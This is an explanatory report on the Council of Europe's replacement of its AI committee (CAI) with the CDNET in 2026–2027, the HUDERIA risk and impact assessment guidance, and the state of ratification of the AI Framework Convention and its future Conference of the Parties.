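# The end of the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the mandate of its successor, 2026–2027

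## How the Committee on Artificial Intelligence ended and what replaced it

The Council of Europe let the mandate of its Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) expire on 31 December 2025. The CAI, a group of government representatives, had negotiated the first binding international treaty on AI. A new body, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), replaced it on 1 January 2026 with a mandate until 31 December 2027. The CDNET inherited the work of finishing guidance on assessing the risks of AI systems, looking after the treaty until the countries that join it have a body of their own, and advising governments on further instruments.

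The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental organisation of 46 member States, based in Strasbourg, that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU countries belong to it, and is best known for the European Court of Human Rights. The member States' foreign ministers form its decision-making body, the Committee of Ministers, but their permanent representatives in Strasbourg, the Ministers' Deputies, take most decisions. Committees of national officials do the drafting.

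Each of these committees works under terms of reference, a document that sets its tasks, deliverables, members and lifetime. The Deputies adopt the terms together with the organisation's two-year budget, so a mandate is firm only for the period that budget covers. The CAI's first terms nominally covered 2022 to 2024, but according to a footnote in the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), the Deputies approved only 2022–2023 outright and left 2024 provisional until the next budget. Every committee therefore comes up for a decision every two years, which makes the end of one less significant than it may sound.

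The CAI was an ad hoc committee, set up for a specific task and able to disband once it had finished. A steering committee oversees a whole policy field, where it plans the work, coordinates with other committees and advises the Committee of Ministers as issues arise. Both kinds have two-year terms, but steering committees can continue for decades. The European Committee on Crime Problems, a steering committee, held its 88th plenary in November 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Ministers’ Deputies Decisions* (2026). The CAI held its 14th and last plenary the same month.

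The treaty that the CAI negotiated, known as the Framework Convention, deals with AI and its effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. A State that ratifies it agrees to keep activities throughout the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The State must have laws or other measures that give effect to general principles including transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, privacy and reliability. It must also provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has significantly affected, and identify and reduce risks in proportion to their severity and likelihood. States must apply these duties to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For the rest of the private sector, each State can either apply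 the Convention's obligations or take other suitable measures. The Convention does not cover national defence. Countries outside Europe can join, and the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page lists the United States and Israel among those that signed on the first day.

### From the CAI to the CDNET

The CAI succeeded an earlier ad hoc committee, the CAHAI, which studied from 2019 to 2021 whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. The CAI's first terms of reference, from January 2022, listed a single deliverable, an "appropriate legal instrument" on AI, due on 15 November 2023. The committee missed that date even though it met six times in 2023 instead of the four it had planned.

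The Deputies therefore had to write the second mandate before the treaty existed. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023) covered 1 January 2024 to 31 December 2025 and listed three deliverables. The draft Framework Convention was due by 30 April 2024, a non-binding method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems (HUDERIA) by the end of that year, and a promotional event for the Convention by the end of 2025. The CAI adopted the HUDERIA Methodology in November 2024, which left the promotional event as the only listed item for its last year. The Deputies had planned for a lighter final year, giving the committee 12 plenary days in 2024 and four in 2025. In effect, they had scheduled the winding-down two years ahead without settling what would follow.

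The committee spent much of 2025 on supporting materials for HUDERIA and adopted the first batch at its last plenary, on 3–5 November. Delegates did not yet know whether the committee would have a successor. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025), the Secretariat (the permanent staff who serve the committee) reminded them that the mandate was about to end and that the Committee of Ministers was still discussing the "possible establishment" of the CDNET. It suggested April 2026 for a first meeting, but only as a planning assumption. An official from the organisation's legal advice directorate explained that the CAI's Bureau, the small group of elected members that prepares plenaries, could go on working with the Secretariat in the meantime, and the delegations supported this.

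Two weeks later, on 18 November 2025, the Ministers' Deputies set up the CDNET at their 1543rd meeting, which dealt with the budget. They adopted its mandate together with the budget and the mandates of other committees. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee of Experts on media regulators* (2025) come from the same document as the CDNET's. According to its title, that document contains the revised terms of reference of the organisation's intergovernmental structures for 2026–2027.

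That may be part of why the public explanation is so limited. The announcement, the Council of Europe's *New Committee Established*, covers the CDNET's tasks but doesn't explain why a new committee was preferred to a third term for the old one. The official summary, the Council of Europe's *Meeting of the Ministers’ Deputies on 18 November 2025* (2025), does not mention the CDNET. It presents the budget as support for Ukraine, for European democracy and for the organisation's influence in the world. A short notice on the Council of Europe's website comes closest to giving a reason. According to the notice, the CAI's terms ran to the end of 2025 so that it could finalise the Convention and prepare HUDERIA, and "This work has been completed."

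That is true of the treaty text and the HUDERIA Methodology, but probably not of the rest of HUDERIA, since seven of the CDNET's eleven deliverables concern it. More plausibly, the remaining work no longer suited an ad hoc committee with a negotiating brief. That work includes overseeing the treaty, coordinating with the other committees that deal with AI, and examining technologies besides AI, none of which has an obvious end date. But the Deputies could have rewritten the CAI's terms to cover all of that, so this explanation is an inference from the new mandate, not a documented motive. The Deputies also did not wait for the organisation's own review. At the November plenary, the Secretariat reported that the Directorate of Internal Oversight had launched an evaluation of the Council of Europe's work on AI, which it expected to guide the organisation's future role in the field. The evaluators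 were still preparing to ask CAI members for their views.

From January to mid-April 2026 the CDNET had no chair and no Bureau, and some governments had not yet named their members. The Secretariat was still asking them to do so on 13 March, in a letter included in the Council of Europe's *Admission of Former CAI Observers Following Written Procedure* (2026). In the meantime, the former CAI Bureau held consultative meetings with the Secretariat on 30 January and 10 March, worked out how to admit civil society observers, and helped to prepare the documents for the first plenary. It no longer had formal powers, and the CDNET's members decided in writing whether to admit the observers. The CAI's former chair later told the new committee that the interim work had concentrated on promoting the Convention, through nearly one hundred activities.

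The first plenary took place in Strasbourg in April 2026. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) dates it to 15–17 April, while its news item, *CDNET holds its first plenary meeting in Strasbourg* (2026), gives 16–17 April. The report includes a thematic conference that took up the first day, which left two days for 19 agenda items. The Secretariat had promised continuity in November, and the new committee kept it at least in its leadership. The members elected Mario Hernández Ramos of Spain as chair and Thomas Schneider of Switzerland as vice-chair, the same posts they had held in the CAI. Two of the seven other Bureau members, from Türkiye and the United Kingdom, had also served on the CAI's Bureau.

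### What changed in the mandate

The terms of reference changed much more than the people did. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) list 17 main tasks, compared with 10 in the CAI's last terms, and widen the committee's remit from a single subject to a broader field.

| | CAI, 2024–2025 | CDNET, 2026–2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Ad hoc committee | Steering committee |
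| Scope | A legal framework for AI | Intergovernmental work on new and emerging technologies, including AI |
| Deliverables | 3 | 11 |
| Planned plenary days | 12 in 2024, 4 in 2025 | 6 in 2026, 6 in 2027 |
| Planned Bureau days | 4 in 2024, 2 in 2025 | 4 in 2026, 4 in 2027 |
| Meeting budget | €222,000 in 2024, €108,700 in 2025 | No figure in the published extract |

The two committees' scopes differ a little less than the table suggests. The CAI's terms also allowed for additional instruments, binding or not, on AI in specific sectors, if the Committee of Ministers approved. The CDNET now has a standing instruction to assess needs and propose common responses, "including standard-setting activities", across its field. The committee itself decides how far that field extends beyond AI, and members began arguing about it at the first plenary.

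The CDNET has 12 planned plenary days for eleven deliverables, whereas the CAI had 16 over two years for three, one of which was an event. The CAI also tended to overrun, and the dates of its meetings add up to 14 days in 2024 and five in 2025. Some of the CDNET's work will happen outside the plenaries. The Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET* lists four online working group meetings in May and June 2026, each an afternoon long. It lists the second plenary for 21–23 October 2026 and the third for 6–8 April 2027, so a fourth, later in 2027, would be the last under this mandate. The deliverables range from parts of the HUDERIA guidance to a strategic vision for emerging technologies. The Deputies gave all eleven the same top priority, so the committee has no official ranking to follow if time runs short.

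For 2024, the Deputies budgeted €180,500 for the CAI's plenaries, €21,500 for its Bureau and €20,000 for working groups. For 2025, they budgeted €95,500 for plenaries, €13,200 for the Bureau and nothing for working groups. These sums cover travel, daily allowances, interpretation, translation and printing, but not the CAI's staff of one administrator and half an assistant's post. The published extract of the terms of its successor, the CDNET, has no budget table, although the terms of the media regulators' committee, from the same package, do have one. The CAI's plenaries cost between €45,000 and €48,000 each, so a rough guess, ignoring inflation, is that two CDNET plenaries a year would cost a little over €90,000.

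### Members, observers and a dispute over admission

The CDNET's members are the Council of Europe's 46 member States. Each government can send as many officials as it likes, but it has one vote, and the Council of Europe pays the travel costs of one representative (two for the country that holds the chair). Other participants normally have no vote, including the European Union, other Council of Europe bodies, organisations such as UNESCO and the OECD, and the five States with observer status at the Council of Europe (Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States).

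One exception, which the CAI's terms did not contain, lets a non-member State that has joined a convention vote in committee meetings about that convention if no treaty body yet brings all its parties together. A country such as Canada or Japan could therefore gain a vote on Framework Convention business by ratifying, while remaining an observer for everything else. The rule refers to States, so it does not obviously apply to the European Union.

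Turnout at the first plenary was high. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2026) records 44 of the 46 member States as present, 16 of them only online; Armenia and Iceland sent apologies. The United States sent one person, an economic assistant from its observer office in Strasbourg. That was a small delegation for a country that had signed the Convention on the day it opened for signature, though one attendance list is weak evidence of a government's policy. Canada and Japan each registered four people, most of them online. Mexico's only representative was also listed for a non-governmental network applying for observer status.

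Some other States have observer status with the CDNET alone. Its terms carry over nine from the CAI: Argentina, Australia, Cameroon, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Ghana, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. By April, Brazil and Cabo Verde had joined them on the participants' list, although the Deputies had postponed Brazil's request in February. Kazakhstan, Morocco and Tunisia attended as neighbourhood partners of the Council of Europe. South Korea and Egypt attended as guests, and both have asked for observer status.

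Civil society organisations need the unanimous agreement of the member States to be admitted to the CDNET. The former CAI Bureau split the applicants into two groups. Former CAI observers went through a written procedure in which silence counted as consent, and 24 were admitted this way before the plenary. New applicants had to present themselves at a hearing, and ten were admitted, bringing the total to 34. The category is broad and includes digital rights groups and trade unions as well as the International Chamber of Commerce and the standards bodies ISO and IEC. Human Rights Watch, Access Now and Fair Trials were observers under the CAI's last terms of reference, but none of them was on the March list of former observers that had applied to the CDNET. The new terms also omit the Council of Europe's partner internet companies, which the CAI's terms named.

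The members disagreed over one application, from the International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), an Amsterdam-based network of 36 organisations in 26 countries that monitors hate speech online. Türkiye objected to its admission on 16 April, and the Secretariat recorded no reason for the objection in the draft report. The committee at first accepted the objection unanimously and closed the matter. The next day the Netherlands moved to reconsider, and the members reopened the matter but did not reach agreement.

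In such a deadlock, the rules allow two-thirds of a committee's members, or 31 of the 46 in the CDNET, to ask to refer the question to the Committee of Ministers. The Secretariat put this to a written vote in a letter to the members, with a deadline of 8 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). A vote in favour would only refer the decision on whether to admit INACH. Without one, INACH stays out because the members are not unanimous. In the draft report of the plenary, also dated 8 June 2026, INACH's admission is still pending.

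## Finishing the HUDERIA risk and impact assessment guidance

Most of the CDNET's deliverables concern HUDERIA, which public bodies and companies can use at any stage of an AI system's life to assess its risks and decide what to do about them. The HUDERIA Methodology describes the process in general terms, and the HUDERIA Model adds materials such as questions, guidance and templates. The CAI finished the Methodology and one part of the Model.

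The idea dates from the CAHAI, which asked the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, for a first proposal. Two non-profit organisations, ECNL and Data & Society, warned at the time that a workable method would take a lot of development and testing. The Council of Europe's Secretariat promised "clear, concrete and objective criteria" and a uniform approach to risk in an early confidential draft, which the civil liberties group Statewatch has put online. The text the CAI adopted on 28 November 2024 is much looser. The committee also postponed the questionnaires and detailed guidance until 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement by the Council of the Context Based Risk Analysis (COBRA) Resources* (2025).

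### How an assessment runs

The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) has four elements, followed by repeated review. Users can reorder the elements or apply only some of them.

Context-based risk analysis (COBRA) normally comes first. The team describes the system's purpose, its data, the people it could affect and how far humans will control it. It then looks for risk factors, meaning features of the system or its surroundings that make harm more likely without necessarily causing it. Next, it maps the possible impacts and gives each one an initial grade. The last step is triage, when the team decides whether to end the assessment because the risks are minor, continue it, or abandon the system. To help decide, the team uses a list of "zero questions", which include whether an existing process would do the job better,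 whether the data are good enough, whether the effects would be fair across groups, and whether the organisation has the staff and money to manage the risks.

The stakeholder engagement process is optional. The team identifies who could be affected, considers how its members' backgrounds limit what they notice, sets objectives, chooses a method such as interviews, and carries it out. In the risk and impact assessment, the team then examines the possible harms in more depth, mainly for systems that looked risky at triage. It works out how each harm could come about, looks for harms it missed, and grades them all again.

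In the mitigation plan, the team chooses a response to each harm. The options, in order of preference, are to avoid the harm, reduce it, restore affected people to their earlier position, or compensate them. The plan also sets out who is responsible for each measure and, where appropriate, how affected people can seek a remedy. Reviews continue until the system is retired. The Methodology sets no fixed interval for them, but changes in the data, the system, the law or the population can all be reasons for another review.

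The team grades each impact on four criteria:

- **Scale** is the seriousness of the harm.
- **Scope** covers how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and how long the effects last.
- **Reversibility** is how far people could return to the position they were in before, and how much effort that would take.
- **Probability** is the likelihood that the harm will occur.

Scale, scope and reversibility together make up severity. The adopted text contains no numerical score, thresholds or formula for combining these criteria. Users can create a points system or a risk matrix, or rely on judgement. The main advice is to consider harms that are grave for a few people as well as those that are mild for many, and, for democracy and the rule of law, effects that are widespread and lasting. Two competent teams could therefore follow the Methodology and still grade the same system differently.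 A common score would make their results easier to compare, but governments are unlikely to agree on how many minor harms equal one wrongful detention, which such a score would have to specify.

### The COBRA resources

The CAI adopted the first supporting materials on 5 November 2025, as a "non-legally binding sui generis tool" (one that fits no existing category), according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2025). They went to the Ministers' Deputies as document CM(2025)154-add. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) reprints them in five parts:

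- Part A has ten questions about where the system will be used. They cover the sector, existing regulation, the number of people affected, past discrimination, children and the environment.
- Part B has 16 questions about design and development, including alternatives to AI, cybersecurity, data quality, testing and human oversight.
- Part C has eight questions about deployment, such as whether operators have enough training, how people could misuse the system and how close it is to the final decision.
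- Part E describes 17 areas of concern, from physical integrity to the rule of law, with examples of AI risks and the treaty articles that may apply.
- Part F lists 35 domains, such as border control and financial services, and matches each to areas in Part E.

There is no Part D. The CAI considered one but left the question open, and the published text does not explain what it would have contained.

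On 25 February 2026 the Deputies "took note" of the COBRA resources, in a one-sentence decision published as the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026). Taking note records that the Deputies have received a text, and the CAI had sent them the document for this purpose. It does not make the text a Committee of Ministers recommendation to governments, commit the Deputies to its contents, or create a duty for anyone. The printed edition and the organisation's web page, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA*, both state that the Committee of Ministers "approved" COBRA, which is stronger than the decision's wording. The difference has little practical effect because the guidance would be non-binding either way, but citing COBRA as endorsed by the ministers overstates its status.

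The most basic objection to HUDERIA is that nobody has to use it. According to its preface, COBRA represents neither best practice nor a minimum standard, so an organisation could skip every difficult question and still truthfully claim to have drawn on HUDERIA. The usual reply is that Chapter V of the Framework Convention requires the States that join it to have measures for assessing and reducing AI risks, and HUDERIA is one way to meet that requirement. A State could also make the method compulsory under its own law. This is a good answer to the worry that nobody will have to assess anything, but a weaker one on the quality of assessments, because HUDERIA provides no test of whether a finished assessment is good enough.

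The Council of Europe is also inconsistent about how HUDERIA relates to the Framework Convention. The COBRA preface states that HUDERIA "is not a means for implementing the Framework Convention", but the CDNET's terms of reference present Component 1 of the Model as support for implementing the Convention. In comments to the Congress of Local and Regional Authorities (Council of Europe, 2026), the CDNET went further and called the Model its "principal operational instrument" for giving effect to the Convention. The preface protects governments that want to use their own methods, but the CDNET's description is probably closer to how the committee hopes they will use HUDERIA.

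### An illustration: ranking benefit claims

The following case is invented, but the questions are real COBRA questions, shortened. A city receives 20,000 applications a year for an emergency housing benefit. It wants an AI system to rank them by urgency so that caseworkers handle the most urgent first, and it plans to train the system on past decisions.

| COBRA question | The city's answer |
|---|---|
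| A.3.2: How many people will the system affect? | About 20,000 applicants a year, plus their families. |
| A.4.2: Will it have a significant or disproportionate impact on vulnerable people? | Yes. All the applicants are short of money and some are homeless. |
| B.1.1: What else could meet the need? | A simple rule that puts people with an eviction date first. |
| B.5.1: Are the data representative, accurate and complete enough? | Doubtful. Files are often incomplete for people who struggled with the form. |
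| B.6.6: Does the design allow for human review? | Partly. Caseworkers can change the order, but they cannot see the reasons for it. |
| C.5.1: Is the system highly automated? | Not on paper, but busy staff may simply follow the ranking. |
| C.7.1: How directly does it take or inform decisions? | It refuses nobody, but it largely determines who waits. |

Part F places public benefits under family life and social care, a category it matches to seven areas of concern, including privacy, equality, children and social security. Part E's entry on social security includes a warning that mistakes in benefit decisions can be severe and often affect vulnerable people.

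Suppose the team's main concern is that the system will treat gaps in a file as a sign of low urgency. The scale is high, because someone can lose their home if a payment is late. The scope is perhaps 1,000 people a year, most of them in the group least able to complain. Reversibility is poor, since the city can pay arrears but may not be able to get the home back. The team considers the harm probable until tests show otherwise. With no total to calculate, it uses its judgement to class the risk as significant. It also tries the eviction-date rule on old files and finds that the rule misses too many urgent cases, so it continues with the AI system.

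The team then speaks to applicants and advice centres, partly because none of its members has ever claimed the benefit. It learns that people without a fixed address often miss the deadline for sending documents, and this makes the harm look more likely. To avoid the harm, the city sends incomplete files straight to a caseworker, without a ranking. It reduces the remaining risk by setting a maximum wait for every application. Where a delay has already done damage, it promises back payments and help with rehousing, and if that isn't enough, it pays compensation. The city names an official to oversee these measures, tells applicants how to challenge a delay, and plans a new review whenever the benefit rules change.

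Another city could give the same answers and reasonably decide to drop the system. HUDERIA leaves the decision to each city but provides a record of what the city considered, which a court, an auditor or a journalist could examine if the city published it.

The example also suggests how much work an assessment takes. Parts A to C contain 34 questions, many with several parts, and the explanation of B.5.1 alone lists seven kinds of data problem. The Methodology recommends a team with both technical and non-technical experts. A five-person company probably doesn't have the lawyer, data scientist and caseworker that a city may have. CDNET members stressed in April that HUDERIA must be practical for small and medium-sized firms.

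Triage can spare low-risk systems the full process, but it is the last step of COBRA, so a small firm has to do a good deal of analysis before it finds out that it can stop. The firm could use only some of the questions, but choosing the right ones takes expertise too. Templates and an interactive tool would help more. Experts outlined such a tool to the CAI in November 2025, when the Secretariat proposed a feasibility study, and the CDNET welcomed the idea the following April. At that point, the Council of Europe's draft report of the plenary still described the tool as "potential".

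### What the CDNET still has to finish

The CAI finished only COBRA, which is half of the first of the Model's five components, despite the Council of Europe's notice that the CAI's work "has been completed". The Council of Europe's news item *CAI Concludes with Final Plenary Meeting* (2025) is more accurate, since its headline calls COBRA the "first part" of the Model. In 2024 the CAI had expected to adopt the Model in 2025.

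The deadlines below come from the CDNET's terms of reference.

| Deliverable | Deadline | Last reported state |
|---|---|---|
| Component 1: risk analysis and stakeholder engagement | 31 December 2026 | COBRA adopted; stakeholder guidance under revision |
| Component 2: roles and responsibilities | 31 December 2026 | Draft in preparation for the October 2026 plenary |
| Online platform, with the OECD, for sharing examples of use | 30 June 2027 | No separate item on the April 2026 agenda |
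| Component 3: procurement guidelines | 31 December 2027 | Working group met on 9 June 2026 |
| Component 4: report on interoperability clauses | 31 December 2027 | Working group met on 22 June 2026 |
| Component 5: templates and workflow | 31 December 2027 | Postponed until the other components are further along |
| Paper on the needs of HUDERIA users | 31 December 2027 | No separate item on the April 2026 agenda |

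Component 1 was the most advanced in April, because the CAI had examined a draft of the stakeholder guidance. Members disagreed about how much of it should be specific to AI, and some wanted more attention to people a system affects only indirectly. Members had until 29 May to send written comments, after which the committee was to examine a new version in writing. For Component 2, which deals with who is responsible for what during an AI project, members had only a discussion paper. They asked the chair and the Secretariat to turn it into a draft the committee could adopt at its next plenary.

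That plenary was due on 21–23 October 2026. The Council of Europe's list of meetings, as of 12 November, gives the date but no decisions, so it is unclear whether the committee adopted either component. The deadline for both is 31 December. If the October plenary did not settle them, the members could still adopt them in writing. Otherwise the components would have to wait for the April 2027 plenary, more than three months after the deadline.

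The printed edition of HUDERIA refers users to questions for identifying the most relevant stakeholders, advice on how far to involve them, and examples of methods. The CDNET was to develop and adopt all of these in 2026. If they are delayed, a team that has finished COBRA will have only an outline for the next element. It will also lack the promised guidance on roles, which is part of the first step.

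Components 3 to 5 have another year. The procurement guidelines could have the widest reach, since public bodies buy many of their AI systems and have the most influence over a supplier before they sign a contract. CDNET members showed strong interest in them. A second working group meeting on procurement was planned for mid-September, but it does not appear on the November list. Leaving the templates until last makes sense because they depend on the other components, but it will probably delay the part that small organisations need most.

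Component 4 is relevant to the objection that HUDERIA duplicates other assessments. The EU AI Act will require public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment for many high-risk systems. A city in an EU country might have to do that, a data protection assessment and whatever its technical standards require before it considers HUDERIA. One of HUDERIA's stated aims is compatibility with the AI Act, international standards and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute. Yet under COBRA, other assessments can serve as supporting evidence but "do not replace or merge with it".

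Supporters can reply that HUDERIA covers democracy and the rule of law as well as individual rights, and that it is available to countries outside the EU that have no equivalent. Organisations can also use parts of it in assessments they already have to do. Open conflict with EU law seems unlikely, since the European Commission was satisfied that COBRA reflected the EU's comments and the Council of the EU recorded no reservations from member countries' delegations. Duplication is harder to rule out. Component 4 could provide a table matching HUDERIA questions to the AI Act and the main standards, which would let organisations do the work once. In April, however, members were still discussing what "interoperability" meant, and the deliverable is a mapping report, which could describe the overlap without reducing it.

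### What use has shown so far

The Council of Europe has done more to train people in HUDERIA than to test the method. The HUDERIA Academy brought around 90 people to Strasbourg on 16–18 June 2025, including staff of justice ministries, data protection authorities, security services and parliaments. The Council of Europe's report of the last CAI plenary describes the initial feedback as positive and notes that several delegations were new to the method. In September 2025, officials at a workshop in Bucharest applied HUDERIA to a cybercrime scenario. Morgan Briggs of the Alan Turing Institute told the CAI that the exercise let them examine risks in data collection, model behaviour and dealings with stakeholders.

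These events are evidence that officials are interested in HUDERIA and can follow it with trainers present, but not that it makes AI systems safer. To show that, someone would have to document a real system that its developers redesigned, restricted or abandoned because of an assessment, and ideally show that their existing checks would have missed the problem.

The Ukrainian pilot came closest to such a test, because it involved real companies. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation used HUDERIA in its sandbox for AI and blockchain startups, a programme in which young companies develop products with advice from the authorities. Olha Osinska, who runs the sandbox, presented the pilot to the CAI in November 2025. Italy asked how the authorities benefited, and the Ukrainian delegation replied that the authorities learned what problems companies face and could use this in later policy.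 The meeting report gives no example of a product that changed. The Academy, the workshop and the pilot all began before the CAI adopted COBRA, so they provide little evidence of how the final questions work in practice.

Evidence from 2026 is also limited. Several civil society organisations told the CDNET in April that they use HUDERIA or draw inspiration from it, but the draft report gives no details. Experts and practitioners discussed COBRA in Strasbourg on 12–13 February, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* (2026). They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. An academy on health, which the Secretariat is preparing with the OECD and the Council of Europe's biomedicine committee, will train more people.

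The online platform with the OECD, due in June 2027, could fill the gap, because it is meant to collect and share experience of applying HUDERIA. The terms of reference give "successful use cases" in the public sector as an example of what it should contain. A platform limited to successes would leave out assessments that changed nothing, and might also leave out those that led an organisation to drop a system.

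## Bringing the Convention into force and setting up its Conference of the Parties

Organisations can already use HUDERIA, but the underlying Framework Convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, and at the start of December 2026 it had two, from the European Union and from Bosnia and Herzegovina. The CDNET acts as custodian of the Convention until the parties have their own body, the Conference of the Parties.

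Under the Council of Europe's terms of reference, the CDNET has a narrow role as the Convention's custodian, which is to "follow and promote" signatures and ratifications. The committee can hold events and ask delegations about progress in their national procedures, but each government decides whether to join. More generally, the committee is to examine the conventions in its care at regular intervals, if resources allow, and report to the Committee of Ministers.

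None of the CDNET's eleven deliverables covers bringing the Convention into force, drafting the Conference's rules of procedure, or drafting a format for the reports that parties will have to send to the Conference. There is little sign that anyone in Strasbourg has started on the rules or the format. One of the 19 agenda items at the April 2026 plenary dealt with the Convention, and according to the Council of Europe's draft report, members used it to exchange news about signatures, ratifications and AI policy. The working groups they set up deal with HUDERIA and trends in the use of AI.

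There is a reasonable case for leaving the rules to the Conference, because the parties have to adopt them and 27 of the CDNET's 46 members are EU countries that may never become parties in their own right. But the Conference will have only a year to agree on them, and a paper setting out the options would save it time. The Secretariat would be the obvious author because it will serve both the Conference and the CDNET.

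### Counting to five

By signing, a country shows that it intends to join the Convention, but it is bound only once it ratifies, accepts or approves it. Under Article 30 (Council of Europe, 2024), five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member States, must do so before the Convention can enter into force.

The EU ratified the Convention on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had consented in March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Because the EU is not a member State of the Council of Europe, its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member States. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), and its ratification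 counts towards both. The Council of Europe's list for November shows no further signature or ratification.

The Convention therefore needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from Council of Europe member States. The EU has decided that only the Union, and not its individual members, should become a party, which for now rules out more than half of those States.

| Who can ratify | Number | Signed | Ratified | Counts towards the three? |
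|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member States in the EU | 27 | 0 | 0 | Yes, but EU policy rules it out for now |
| Other member States | 19 | 15 | 1 | Yes |
| European Union | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Non-member States that helped to negotiate the treaty | 11 | 5 | 0 | No |

The third ratification is most likely to come from one of the 14 non-EU member States that have signed but not ratified, among them Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not signed. The ratification could also come from outside Europe, where Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed.

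The requirement for ratification by three member States could matter more than the total number of ratifications. In April, the delegates of Moldova, Canada and Israel told the CDNET that their governments were trying to speed up ratification. If all three succeeded, the Convention would have five ratifications but only two from member States (Bosnia and Herzegovina and Moldova), so another member State would still need to ratify it.

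Progress has been slow. The Convention gained ten signatories on the first day, in September 2024, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's treaty database. More than two years later, the EU is the only one of the ten to have ratified it. Since the CDNET took over in January 2026, Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania have signed, bringing the total to 21, and the Convention has received its first two ratifications.

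It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the CDNET. The EU had begun its own procedure before the committee existed, and the nearly one hundred promotional activities of early 2026 measure effort rather than results. Ratifications by member States outside the EU are a better test, and one such State has ratified. The committee's Bureau can do little to raise that number directly. Six of its nine members come from EU countries, and the other three come from Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which have signed but not ratified, and Türkiye, which has done neither.

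Some web pages wrongly state that the Convention entered into force on 1 November 2025. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) gives that date and lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified. None of these three had ratified, and France has not signed.

### How the dates fall

The Convention enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification, provided that at least three of the five are member States. If the fifth ratification came on 10 February 2027, the three months would end on 10 May and the Convention would enter into force on 1 June. The Conference would then have twelve months to adopt its rules, and the first parties would have two years to submit their first reports.

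| Fifth ratification | Convention in force | Rules due by | First reports due by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | 1 April 2027 | April 2028 | April 2029 |
| 10 February 2027 | 1 June 2027 | June 2028 | June 2029 |
| 31 August 2027 | 1 December 2027 | December 2028 | December 2029 |
| 1 September 2027 | 1 January 2028 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

If the fifth ratification comes after 31 August 2027, the Convention will enter into force after the CDNET's mandate ends. For the custodian role to continue, the Ministers' Deputies would have to include it in new terms of reference. Even on the fastest schedule in the table, the deadline for adopting the rules falls in 2028, although the Conference could adopt them sooner.

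The custodian role lasts until the Conference "is established upon the Framework Convention's entry into force", which could mean the day the Convention takes effect or the day the Conference first meets. The Convention sets no date for a first meeting, so if the role ends when the Convention takes effect, there might be nobody formally in charge of promoting it for several months.

States that did not take part in the negotiations can join only by invitation from the Committee of Ministers, which cannot issue one until the Convention is in force. This applies to South Korea and Egypt, which told the CDNET in April that they saw the Convention as a useful reference. A government normally applies for an invitation by letter (Council of Europe, 2025). Every existing party must then agree to the invitation, which stays valid for five years.

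### What the Conference will do

The Conference will consist of representatives of the parties. The Secretary General of the Council of Europe convenes it "whenever necessary", and must do so if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks. According to the explanatory report, the Council of Europe's official commentary on the treaty, however, the Conference can meet only after such a request. The treaty's wording should prevail over the report's, so the Secretary General could probably call the first meeting without a request.

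Much of the Conference's work will be discussion. The parties can look for problems in how the Convention is working, share information about new laws and technologies, hold public hearings and help parties settle disputes. They can also propose amendments and give the Committee of Ministers their opinion on amendments proposed by others.

The most useful power of the Conference of the Parties is probably to recommend how to interpret or apply the Convention. For example, the Convention requires procedural safeguards where an AI system "significantly impacts" human rights but does not define the phrase, so the Conference could recommend a definition. According to the explanatory report, such a recommendation would not be legally binding, but the parties should take it into account in good faith as their joint opinion.

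Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining and "periodically" after that, at intervals the Convention does not specify. The report must cover what the party has done to apply the Convention to public authorities and to address the risks from private companies. The Conference decides on the format under its rules of procedure. If the parties could not agree on those rules, the first reports might fall due before the Conference had decided on their format. The explanatory report encourages the parties to invite information from countries that have signed but not ratified.

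The parties will in effect review one another, since the Convention does not create an independent expert committee to check their reports. Nor does it create a complaints procedure for individuals or a penalty for reporting late. In its online brochure, the Council of Europe says the Conference determines how far parties implement the Convention and helps to ensure that they comply. That goes further than the treaty, under which the parties "consult" to help the Convention work.

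The rules of procedure could narrow the gap, for instance by requiring parties to publish their reports and letting civil society organisations submit their own evidence. According to the explanatory report, the rules have to ensure that follow-up is effective, which a party could cite in support of such provisions. The parties also have to pay for the work. The Council of Europe's ordinary budget covers the member States' share, and parties outside the organisation contribute separately.

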